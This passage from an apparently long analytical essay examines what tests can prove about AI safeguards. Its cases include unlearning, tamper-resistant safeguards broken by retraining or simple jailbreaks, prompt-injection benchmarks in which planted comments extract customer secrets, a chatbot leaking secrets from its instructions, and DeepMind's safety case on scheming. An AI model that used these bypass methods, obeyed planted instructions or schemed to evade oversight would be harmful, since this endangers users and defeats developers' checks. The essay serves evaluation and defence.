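If the model had only learned to withhold dates, training it to give some of them could make it give the others as well. This would not happen if the method had removed the facts, because learning the date of one event would not help the model date another.

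The researchers tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model, and used only versions whose performance on other tasks had fallen by at most 5%. For facts learned in the model's original training, retraining the unlearned versions brought their accuracy to at least 88% of what the original model reached after the same retraining. This ratio doesn't correct for guessing. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, for example, an unlearned version at 88% of that would score 52.8%. Its lead over the 25% expected from guessing would be about 79% of the original model's lead, so most of the information would still be there.

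Two checks support this interpretation. A model that had never seen a set of invented birthdays was retrained on some of them and scored at most 31.2% on the others, so retraining taught it little about facts it didn't know. Another model was deliberately built to know the birthdays but withhold them. Its accuracy rose from 35% to 83% after retraining, so the method could find information that was known to be present.

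Birthdays that researchers added in an extra round of training were easier to remove than facts from the original training. For two of the three methods, retraining recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy. Developers sometimes test unlearning on newly taught facts because they know exactly what the model has learned, but dangerous knowledge usually comes from the original training. These tests may therefore make unlearning look more effective than it would be on dangerous knowledge.

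The test can show that information remains in a model, but it can't confirm that the information has been removed. A model might store each fact in a different part of its weights, and then training it on some facts would not reveal the others. Safety may also not require removal, since knowledge that nobody can access does no harm. Deeb and Roger ask developers to state whether a method is meant to remove information or to make it harder to access.

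### Safeguards that should survive retraining

Since anyone can retrain an open-weight model, a test of its safeguards that leaves out retraining leaves out one of the most obvious attackers.

Some developers have tried to train models whose safeguards survive this. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called TAR. During training, TAR repeatedly simulates an attacker who retrains a copy of the model, measures how harmful the copy has become, and adjusts the original so that later copies will be less harmful. If A is the collection of simulated attacks, a(θ) the weights after attack a, and L a measure of the harm that remains possible, TAR tries to reduce

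E over a in A of L(a(θ)),

while keeping the model useful for other tasks. This is an average over attacks that the developers chose, not the maximum over all retraining attacks.

TAR's developers did test it against 28 attacks, mostly variations on retraining, and reported that the safeguards survived hundreds or even thousands of retraining steps. In the version that restricts knowledge about biological weapons, the model's score on WMDP's biology questions started at about 25%, the level of guessing. Two of the attacks failed completely, and a third raised the score to about 45%.

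In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) reran these three attacks five times each, with the same code and settings but different random variation in each run. The original results fell within the range of the new ones, but the best run for each attack scored above 60%, close to the model's score before TAR.

Taking the best run is fair because an attacker can test each retrained copy and keep the most useful one. The developers' original threat model allowed these retraining attacks but in effect limited the attacker to one attempt.

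RepNoise, another safeguard against retraining, had a similar weakness. Its developers' code always presented the training examples in the same order, so repeating the test gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran the test five times. At two of the settings, the most successful run made the protected model about as harmful as the unprotected one. Deeb and Roger recovered as much information from a model protected with RepNoise as from the original.

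An early version of TAR failed without any attack. It scored about 25% on the usual WMDP test, which presents each question as plain text, but above 45% when Qi and colleagues used the model's standard chat format. Some of the higher score may come from good guessing, since always choosing the longest answer would do about as well. But people normally use a chat model in its chat format, so the original test missed what ordinary users could get from the model.

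TAR's developers released a second version for another reason, and it did not have this fault. But it often gave nonsensical answers to harmless biology questions, and it scored 4.8% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the model without TAR. Part of its resistance to attack may come from damage to the model.

Qi and colleagues ask developers to limit their claims about safeguards for open-weight models to the attackers they have tested against thoroughly. They do not conclude that the safeguards are worthless. They compare their recommendation to the certification of safes, where a safe rated TL-15 has to withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A buyer can see that this rating doesn't cover someone with better tools and a whole weekend.

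### Attackers who do not bother to retrain

Even a thorough retraining test would leave out other things people can do with the weights. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested TAR and a newer safeguard, SEAM, which makes a model worse at everything when someone retrains it for harm. They argue that attackers may have no reason to retrain, because the model already contains a lot of harmful knowledge and attackers only have to stop it from refusing.

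The researchers used two well-known methods that need few resources and no retraining. The table shows how often the more effective method got an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer requests from two standard collections harmfully.

| Safeguard | BeaverTails, no attack | BeaverTails, attack | AdvBench, no attack | AdvBench, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training only | 13% | 85% | 5% | 97% |
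| With SEAM | 2% | 73% | 0% | 96% |
| With TAR | 5% | 26% | 4% | 62% |

SEAM looks almost perfect when nobody is attacking, but under attack it reduced harmful answers by 12 percentage points on the first collection and by 1 point on the second.

The attacker could try 96 variants of the method on each request, and a request counted as broken if a judge model labelled any of the answers harmful. Some of the successes may therefore be the judge's mistakes. But the attack remained effective against SEAM when limited to a single variant, which the researchers chose in advance by testing it on other requests. It succeeded on 58% of the BeaverTails requests and 84% of the AdvBench ones.

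The results for TAR are less clear. A single variant chosen in this way succeeded on only 6% of requests in one collection and 30% in another. For a third collection, HarmBench, the paper gives success rates of both 33% and 77% for what appears to be the same full attack on TAR. Kuo and colleagues also trained their own models with TAR to refuse harmful requests, a use for which TAR's developers had reported only marginal benefits. The experiment so provides little evidence about the version of TAR that restricts knowledge of weapons.

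TAR and SEAM were designed to resist retraining, and the new attacks do not contradict a claim limited to that. They do contradict the broader protection that the term "tamper-resistant" might suggest, since a real attacker who downloads a model can use easier methods than retraining. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper for the ICML machine-learning conference, likewise calls resistance to harmful retraining an incomplete notion of tamper resistance, because people who run their own copy of a model can manipulate prompts or internal states much more easily than they can retrain it.

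Kuo and colleagues propose training the safeguard on their attack. They report that this lowers the success rates of their attacks by 10% to 20%. Other researchers can now test the retrained safeguard against attackers who know what it was trained to resist.

### Leaving the knowledge out from the start

If unlearning mostly hides knowledge, developers might do better to prevent a model from learning it. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training data before training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of hazardous biology vocabulary, about 8% of the collection. A milder version used another model to decide which of these documents were safe to keep in the final stage of training. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated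 abilities.

They then acted as the attacker by retraining the filtered models on hazardous biology texts for 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this attack, withstanding more than ten times as much retraining as the other safeguards in the comparison. O'Brien and colleagues note that people can consistently undo earlier safeguards within several hundred steps. An attacker needs more retraining to teach a model knowledge it lacks than to make it recall hidden knowledge.

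This is much stronger evidence than a low score on ordinary questions, but the result still depends on the attacker's budget. The retraining took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost about $100 at the earlier assumed rate of $3 an hour per processor. A well-funded group could spend thousands of times as much and choose its training texts more carefully. No filter can stop someone from eventually teaching a model what was filtered out, so developers can claim only that filtering makes this more expensive.

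O'Brien and colleagues also tested an attacker who supplies the missing knowledge in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a passage containing each answer. The filtered models did well because they could still use the information in the passages. Adding Circuit Breakers, a safeguard that disrupts a model's processing of harmful material, made the models do badly even when given the passage. But when the researchers both retrained the models and supplied the passages, none of the defences worked.

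Testing these attacks only one at a time would have made the two safeguards seem to cover each other's weaknesses. Anyone who has the weights can both retrain the model and supply documents, so a threat model that allows only one of these leaves out an attack they could carry out.

It's less clear how much the attack with passages matters in practice. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document could read it without the model's help. This is reassuring when the answer is a single fact in an abstract, as in their test, but less so if a model could combine many documents or help a beginner apply them, which their multiple-choice questions do not measure.

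### When the developer plays the malicious retrainer

Another approach is to assume that the safeguards will fail. Before releasing an open-weight model, its developer can retrain it for harmful tasks, as a malicious user might, and measure what the retrained model can do. The developer can then judge whether the model would be too dangerous without safeguards, and doesn't have to show that the safeguards work.

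*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (July 2025) presents software for comparing models with and without their safeguards. It found little public evidence that leading developers of open-weight models thoroughly tested what their models could do once someone removed the safeguards. Developers may have run such tests without publishing them, but outsiders could not rely on results they had never seen.

A month later, OpenAI published *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), a study in which it retrained its own model as a malicious user might. This design includes the attacker that ordinary tests leave out. A developer also knows its model better than most outsiders do and usually has more computing power, so its failure to produce a dangerous model is stronger evidence of safety than the same failure by a beginner.

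Such a study gives only a lower bound on what attackers could achieve, despite "worst-case" in the title, because better retraining methods may appear after the release. A developer that wants to release a model also has a reason not to search too hard for evidence against releasing it. Independent testers with the same access would make the result more convincing.

### Claims that need no adversary

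Many useful experiments have no adversary, and adding one would not improve them. This depends on what the researchers claim.

Some experiments without an attacker test whether safeguards survive accidents. For example, a company may download an open-weight model, retrain it on its own documents and unintentionally remove the safeguards. Qi and colleagues say that preventing this would be real progress even if the safeguards did not stop a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues tested for it by retraining their models on Wikipedia articles. The models trained on filtered data did not score higher on hazardous biology afterward, whereas the Circuit Breakers safeguard quickly became ineffective.

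The filtered models' result supports the claim that they resist accidental damage. The failure of Circuit Breakers is evidence against the claim that it resists accidental damage and also against the claim that it resists attackers, because an attacker can also retrain a model on Wikipedia.

Research into how models work may not need an adversary either. O'Brien and colleagues released models trained with and without the filtered-out data so that others could study how removing data changes a model's internals. A finding about where a model stores biological facts could be correct whether or not anyone wants to misuse them. An adversary would matter only if somebody used the finding to argue that a safeguard was secure.

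Researchers can also use a weak or fixed attack to show that a failure is possible. If the attack works, a stronger attacker who can do the same things could use it too. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) tests six defences for AI agents. In one test, an agent must summarise one customer's document, and the text it reads also contains another customer's secret. A planted comment tells the agent to reveal the secret. Each secret is a unique string of characters, so a program can check whether the agent repeated it.

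One defence was to put markers around the outside text and tell the model to treat everything between them as data. In tests on two small models, the models revealed the secret in 9 of 16 runs (56.2%) with this defence and 3 of 16 (18.8%) without it. These are too few runs to conclude that markers generally make leaks more likely, but enough to show that markers can fail to prevent them.

A different defence deleted the other customer's records before the model read anything, and the model never revealed the secret. This result depends less on how cleverly an attacker writes, because the model cannot repeat a string it has not seen. It still depends on each record having a correct label showing which customer it belongs to. Every record in the test had one, but Alpay and Alpay warn that a real system may mislabel documents or mix several customers' information in one passage.

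The paper also states which attackers it leaves out. Each attack was a single fixed text, and the test excludes attackers who adapt over several turns or disguise their instructions. The paper explains that a leaked secret shows the defence failed in that run, while the absence of a leak shows only that the defence passed that particular check. A model that paraphrased the secret would also pass, so a pass doesn't prove that the defence is secure.

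Stating such exclusions is especially important where no standard test includes the missing attacker. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across separate sessions, such as planting text that an agent saves to its memory and acts on weeks later in an unrelated task. Chu classified the papers alone, so the exact counts are uncertain, but several of the papers describe such attacks. An agent with long-term memory could pass every benchmark in the survey without being tested against one. Until a suitable test exists, the developers of such an agent can either write their own or list these attacks among the exclusions.

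## What it shows when no attack has succeeded

In Alpay and Alpay's tests, a leaked secret proved that a defence had failed, while a run without a leak proved much less. Any claim about all the attackers in a threat model is likewise easier to disprove than to prove. Suppose a developer claims that nobody who can only send messages to a chatbot can get past its filter. One such person getting past it would disprove the claim, but the claim would remain unproved even after a thousand people had failed, because the next person might try something new.

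*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) argues that, in computer security generally, we can observe that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that an arbitrary system is secure. So nobody can refute a claim that some measure is necessary for security. To refute "every agent needs an input filter", a critic would have to find an agent without one and show that it is secure. Even if the agent had run for years without trouble, the filter's seller could reply that nobody had attacked the agent properly yet.

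Nasr and colleagues conclude that testers should try as hard as they can to break a defence, and that the best result they can hope for is a failure to prove it broken.

### How much a failed attack tells us

A failed attack is evidence for a defence only if the attack would probably have worked against a worse one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, turns this into a calculation. Let q₁ be the probability that one attempt succeeds against an unsafe system, and q₀ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptably safe one. After n independent failures, the odds that the system is unsafe are multiplied by

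[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

Suppose an unsafe model would answer 1% of harmful prompts and a safe one 0.5%. If a model answers none of 520 prompts, the size of a common test set, the odds that it is unsafe fall by a factor of about 14. If the two rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers the odds by a factor of only about 1.3. Fixed lists of prompts can therefore provide useful evidence about common failures but very little about rare ones, which may be the most dangerous.

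Testers need far fewer attempts if an attack succeeds much more often against unsafe systems than safe ones. If it succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, a single failure divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine. A list of prompts with success rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would need about 4,400 failures to reduce the odds as much. But if an attack succeeds against 90% of both kinds of system, a failure doesn't change the odds. Kaur chose these rates as illustrations, and real testers seldom know the rates for their own attacks.

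Testers can get some idea of how much a failed attack shows by running the same attack on a system they know can be broken. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, suggest training a model to withhold a key unless it receives a particular hidden input, so that a successful attack certainly exists. If the testers' search can't find one there, its failure against a new defence is weak evidence that the defence works.

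For questions about average behaviour, the asymmetry can reverse. If a model's rate of harmful answers is either 1% or 0.5%, one harmful answer in 520 favours the lower rate, because a model with the higher rate would give about five on average. However, an attacker who finds the prompt that produced the harmful answer can reuse it.

### Proofs and fixed rules

Failed attacks are one ground for confidence in a defence, and a mathematical guarantee is another. For an input x, let C(x) be the set of altered inputs that the attacker may use, and let d measure how far two outputs of the model f differ. The greatest change the attacker can cause is

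δ*(x) = max over x′ in C(x) of d(f(x), f(x′)).

Schwinn and colleagues explain that an attack gives a lower bound on this maximum, while a proof, called a certificate, gives an upper bound that no attacker within the limits can exceed. Suppose an attack fools an image classifier on 200 of 1,000 pictures, and certificates show that 650 others are safe. The number of vulnerable pictures is then between 200 and 350, however clever future attackers are.

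The certificates cover only the changes in C(x). A proof about small changes to each pixel doesn't cover a line drawn across the picture, which was enough to defeat the digit classifier that Gilmer and colleagues tested. The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued that even mathematical theorems evolve as people find counterexamples. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) draws on his argument to propose that security claims should evolve in the same way. A counterexample to a certified defence will usually show that its assumptions left out something a real attacker could do.

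Certificates are also hard to produce for language models. Many certification methods didn't scale to large image datasets or needed much more computation, and a large gap often remained between what attacks achieved and what proofs ruled out. Schwinn and colleagues expect these problems to be worse for language models, which are larger and accept text of any length.

Fixed rules enforced outside the model are a third ground for confidence, and a more practical one for agents. For example, a program might let an agent send money only to accounts on an approved list. An attacker may get the model to try to pay someone else, but the program will block the payment. The attacker must then do harm through permitted actions, get the list changed or find a way round the program.

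Narisetty and colleagues relate such programs to a 1972 standard, which requires a security monitor to check every action, resist tampering and be small enough for people to verify. Engineers can check the code for these properties without imagining every text an attacker might write. They still have to choose the right rules, and a correct rule may not cover every harm.

CaMeL, one of the systems compared, tracks where data came from and who may receive it. Its developers reported no successful injections within their threat model. Under attack, the agent completed 77% of its tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. But the developers also demonstrated two side channels, or indirect routes by which information leaks. In one, the attacker triggers an error whose occurrence reveals something about private data without moving the data, so rules about where the data can go don't prevent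 the leak.

### Progent under a hand-made attack

Narisetty and colleagues tested one defence of this type, Progent, with an adaptive attack. The attack targeted the language model that can revise Progent's list of permitted actions. It presented the harmful action as a routine, already approved step to try to get the model to permit it.

The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, which also wrote Progent's permissions. The experiments used AgentDojo's simulated banking, Slack messaging and office tasks, with its standard attack text for comparison. Each result is the average of three runs.

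| Attack success rate | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office tasks | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The banking results are the best evidence for Progent. The standard attack's success rate fell by nine-tenths, while the agent still completed 31.9% of its ordinary tasks. In Slack, task completion fell from 47.5% to 20.8%, so some attacks may have failed only because the agent was doing less. The office tasks don't test Progent, because the undefended agent also ignored the planted instructions. Excluding the office tasks, the averages would be about 39%, 6% and 4%.

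The 2.6% success rate is harder to interpret, because Narisetty and colleagues never ran the adaptive attack on an undefended agent. They suspect that disguising the instruction made the agent itself less likely to follow it, and acknowledge that the low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. If the attack would have succeeded 26% of the time without Progent, Progent prevented nine-tenths of those successes, but if it would have succeeded only 5% of the time, Progent prevented about half.

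In banking, the adaptive attack did slightly better than the standard one. The researchers dismiss the rise of 1.8 percentage points as within one standard deviation, but it is a little larger than either standard deviation they report (0.7 and 1.3). Even so, three runs are too few to settle whether the rise is real. The runs also used the same tasks, the same attack and a setting that minimizes variation in the agent's answers, so they mainly show that the result can be repeated under the same conditions.

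The researchers acknowledge that their work is preliminary and not peer reviewed, and that it covers one defence, one weak model, one attack template and a small selection of tasks. They didn't try an optimised attack or one confined to actions that Progent already permits. Progent also needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model per task. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same approach, so they had a commercial reason to welcome a good result. Progent's developers had earlier reported success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2% for their adaptive attacks, using the stronger GPT-4o. The two studies agree, but neither tested Progent with the kind of attack that broke most of the twelve defences in the 2025 retest.

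### No leaks in 15,000 attacks

A much larger test concerned secrets hidden in a chatbot's instructions. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro three made-up credentials and told it to act as a bot with a certain name. A second copy of Gemini attacked it, writing ten prompts per round for up to 500 rounds. After each round, the attacker revised the five best prompts, studied the chatbot's replies, and tried strategies it had rarely or never used.

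Five of the defences relied on instructions to the model or on screening what the user typed. All five eventually leaked most or all of the secrets, after between 39 and 277 rounds. Only the output filter, a simple program that blocks any reply containing text copied from the chatbot's instructions, prevented leaks. The researchers ran it three times alone and three times with the other defences, and report no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Six runs of 5,000 attacks would make 30,000, so 15,000 may be the total for each arrangement.

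The usual way to interpret zero successes comes from statistics. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that n independent attacks all fail, equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

With n = 15,000, the upper limit is 0.02%. If the true rate were higher, 15,000 failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. Medical researchers call this calculation the rule of three and use it when a trial finds no cases of a suspected side effect. For such trials, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing harms from treatments, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, how many patients they studied and for how long.

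Deep and colleagues checked for leaks with nearly the same test that the filter used. Their scoring program searched each reply for an exact copy of a secret, the bot's name, or seven or more consecutive words from the instructions. The filter blocked replies that contained text from those instructions. The researchers acknowledge that a reworded or encoded secret could get past both the filter and the scoring program. Finding zero leaks therefore shows that the filter reliably blocked the copies it was built to detect, as one would expect of a simple program, but not that no information got out.

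Many of the attacks also didn't test the filter. When the researchers removed it from the combined defences, only 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked anything, and none of those leaked a secret. At that rate, about 69 of the 15,000 attacks on the combined defences would have leaked something without the filter. Since nothing leaked with the filter in place, it could still miss up to about 4% of such leaks. The runs with the filter alone were a harder test, because the unprotected model revealed everything within ten rounds.

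The rule of three also requires independent attempts, but each round of attacks built on earlier ones. If each 500-round run counts as one attempt, the result is zero successes in six, and the same calculation gives an upper limit of 39%. The attacker may also have had little to learn from, because every prompt scored zero with the filter on, so it couldn't use the scores to choose which prompts to keep.

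Even with independent attempts, the limit of 0.02% would apply only to attacks drawn in the same way. Let Q(a) be the probability that the attacking program writes attack a, and p(a) the probability that this attack succeeds. The rule puts a limit on

Σ Q(a)p(a), summed over all attacks a,

which is an average weighted by how often the program writes each attack. An attack that always works but that the program writes once in a million attempts adds only 0.0001% to this average. A person who thinks of that attack will succeed every time. If the program can never write it, no number of further runs will reveal the weakness.

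Dividing the attacks by strategy helps a little. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, explains that researchers can apply the rule of three to subgroups of patients. If the 15,000 attacks were spread evenly over 40 strategies, each strategy would have 375 attempts and an upper limit of 0.8% on its success rate. But the rule gives no limit for a strategy that nobody tried. Deep and colleagues, for example, didn't test attacks spread over several messages in one conversation.

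An upper limit on the rate of serious leaks can be correct and still mislead, as one of the failed defences shows. This defence, which repeats its security rules at the start and end of the chatbot's instructions, withstood 276 rounds, or 2,760 attacks, with only minor leaks. The rule of three would have put the rate of serious leaks below about 0.11%. In the next round, the chatbot revealed all three secrets. The rate was still well within the limit, at one serious leak in about 2,770 attacks, but the attacker needed only one such leak to succeed.

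Six of the paper's seven authors give addresses at Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing. The paper recommends keeping sensitive AI systems away from the public until tools like Swept AI's have verified their defences. It doesn't report how often the filter blocked replies to ordinary users. People can trust such a filter mostly because they can read its code and see which strings it will catch. Its developers could safely claim that it blocks exact copies of the listed secrets, but they would need other evidence for any broader claim.

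### Who should do the attacking

Developers know where their defence is weakest, but they also want it to hold. Schwinn and colleagues point out that AI companies must balance security against usefulness, and that safety start-ups may have money invested in a particular approach. They think academics are freer to challenge systems. But academics have their own incentives, because breaking a well-known defence makes a good paper and failing to break one usually doesn't. So if nobody has published an attack on a defence, readers can't tell whether ten groups tried and gave up or nobody tried.

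Bug bounties have a similar gap, because companies pay for successes and may have no record of the work that went into failed attempts. A company that reports "no valid submissions" should say how many people took part, for roughly how long, and what they knew. Government institutes can record their failures as well as their successes. They sometimes get access that other outsiders lack, but they depend on companies to grant it, as the UK institute found with Mythos 5.1. It makes sense to have several of these groups test an important defence, since they have different incentives and are likely to miss different things.

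Cost may limit outside testing. Schwinn and colleagues count more than 50 defences from leading machine-learning conferences that later adaptive attacks bypassed. They argued in 2025 that similar testing is unlikely for language models. The models are expensive to run and the attacks inefficient, so many researchers would lack the resources or incentive to test other people's defences.

Outside retests have continued since then. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences later that year, He and colleagues retested several, and Kuo and colleagues retested safeguards for open-weight models. The prediction therefore looks too pessimistic about whether retests would happen, but it looks more accurate about who would have the resources to run them. Nasr's team included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and could also run a large competition. Narisetty and colleagues, with one processor,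 chose a small model, left out AgentDojo's travel tasks because they took too much computing, and didn't run a gradient attack. None of these papers reports the share of published defences that outsiders test, which we would need to know to tell whether retests have become rarer.

Schwinn and colleagues suggest that companies offer researchers access to fixed versions of their models for a guaranteed period, so that a result from January still applies to the model another group tests in June.

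### When the claim is wider than the test

A sound test can still lead to an unsupported claim if the headline leaves out the test's limits. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case that treated its own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, as the adversary. DeepMind argued that the model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers didn't intend. It reasoned that a scheming model would have to be very good at avoiding detection and also understand its own situation, and it concluded from test tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

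In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) compared the safety case's headline claim with its supporting argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on this for three months, and had limited contact with Google DeepMind. They found that the text frequently restricts the claim to severe harm "via scheming". The diagram that summarises the argument omits this restriction, and its top line is that a model in a given deployment "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned".

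Tests of a model's ability to hide things can't rule out a criminal using the model to plan an attack, or the model making a disastrous mistake while trying to help, because neither requires the model to hide anything. Someone who read only that line might think it covered both cases. The diagram's wording is also more certain than the paper's opening summary, which describes the models as "almost certainly incapable" of this kind of harm.

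Other limits are missing from both the headline and the text. The safety case covers "internal deployment", but the reviewers couldn't tell whether this meant Google DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The safety case also doesn't define severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own threshold of over $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

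Barrett and colleagues understood that Google DeepMind had chosen the broad headline deliberately, on the assumption that human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. That may be true, but it is a claim about the oversight as well as the model. Supporting it would require evidence about who checks the model's work, what they can see and how quickly they can stop the model.

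A headline that kept to the argument might read:

> When the named teams inside Google DeepMind use Gemini 2.5 Pro with the listed tools and oversight, the model almost certainly cannot cause more than $1 billion in losses or 100 deaths by scheming.

The test results might still be too weak to support this version of the claim, but a critic would know which results were relevant. A manager deciding whether to deploy the model could also see that the claim doesn't cover misuse or honest mistakes, and ask for separate evidence about them.
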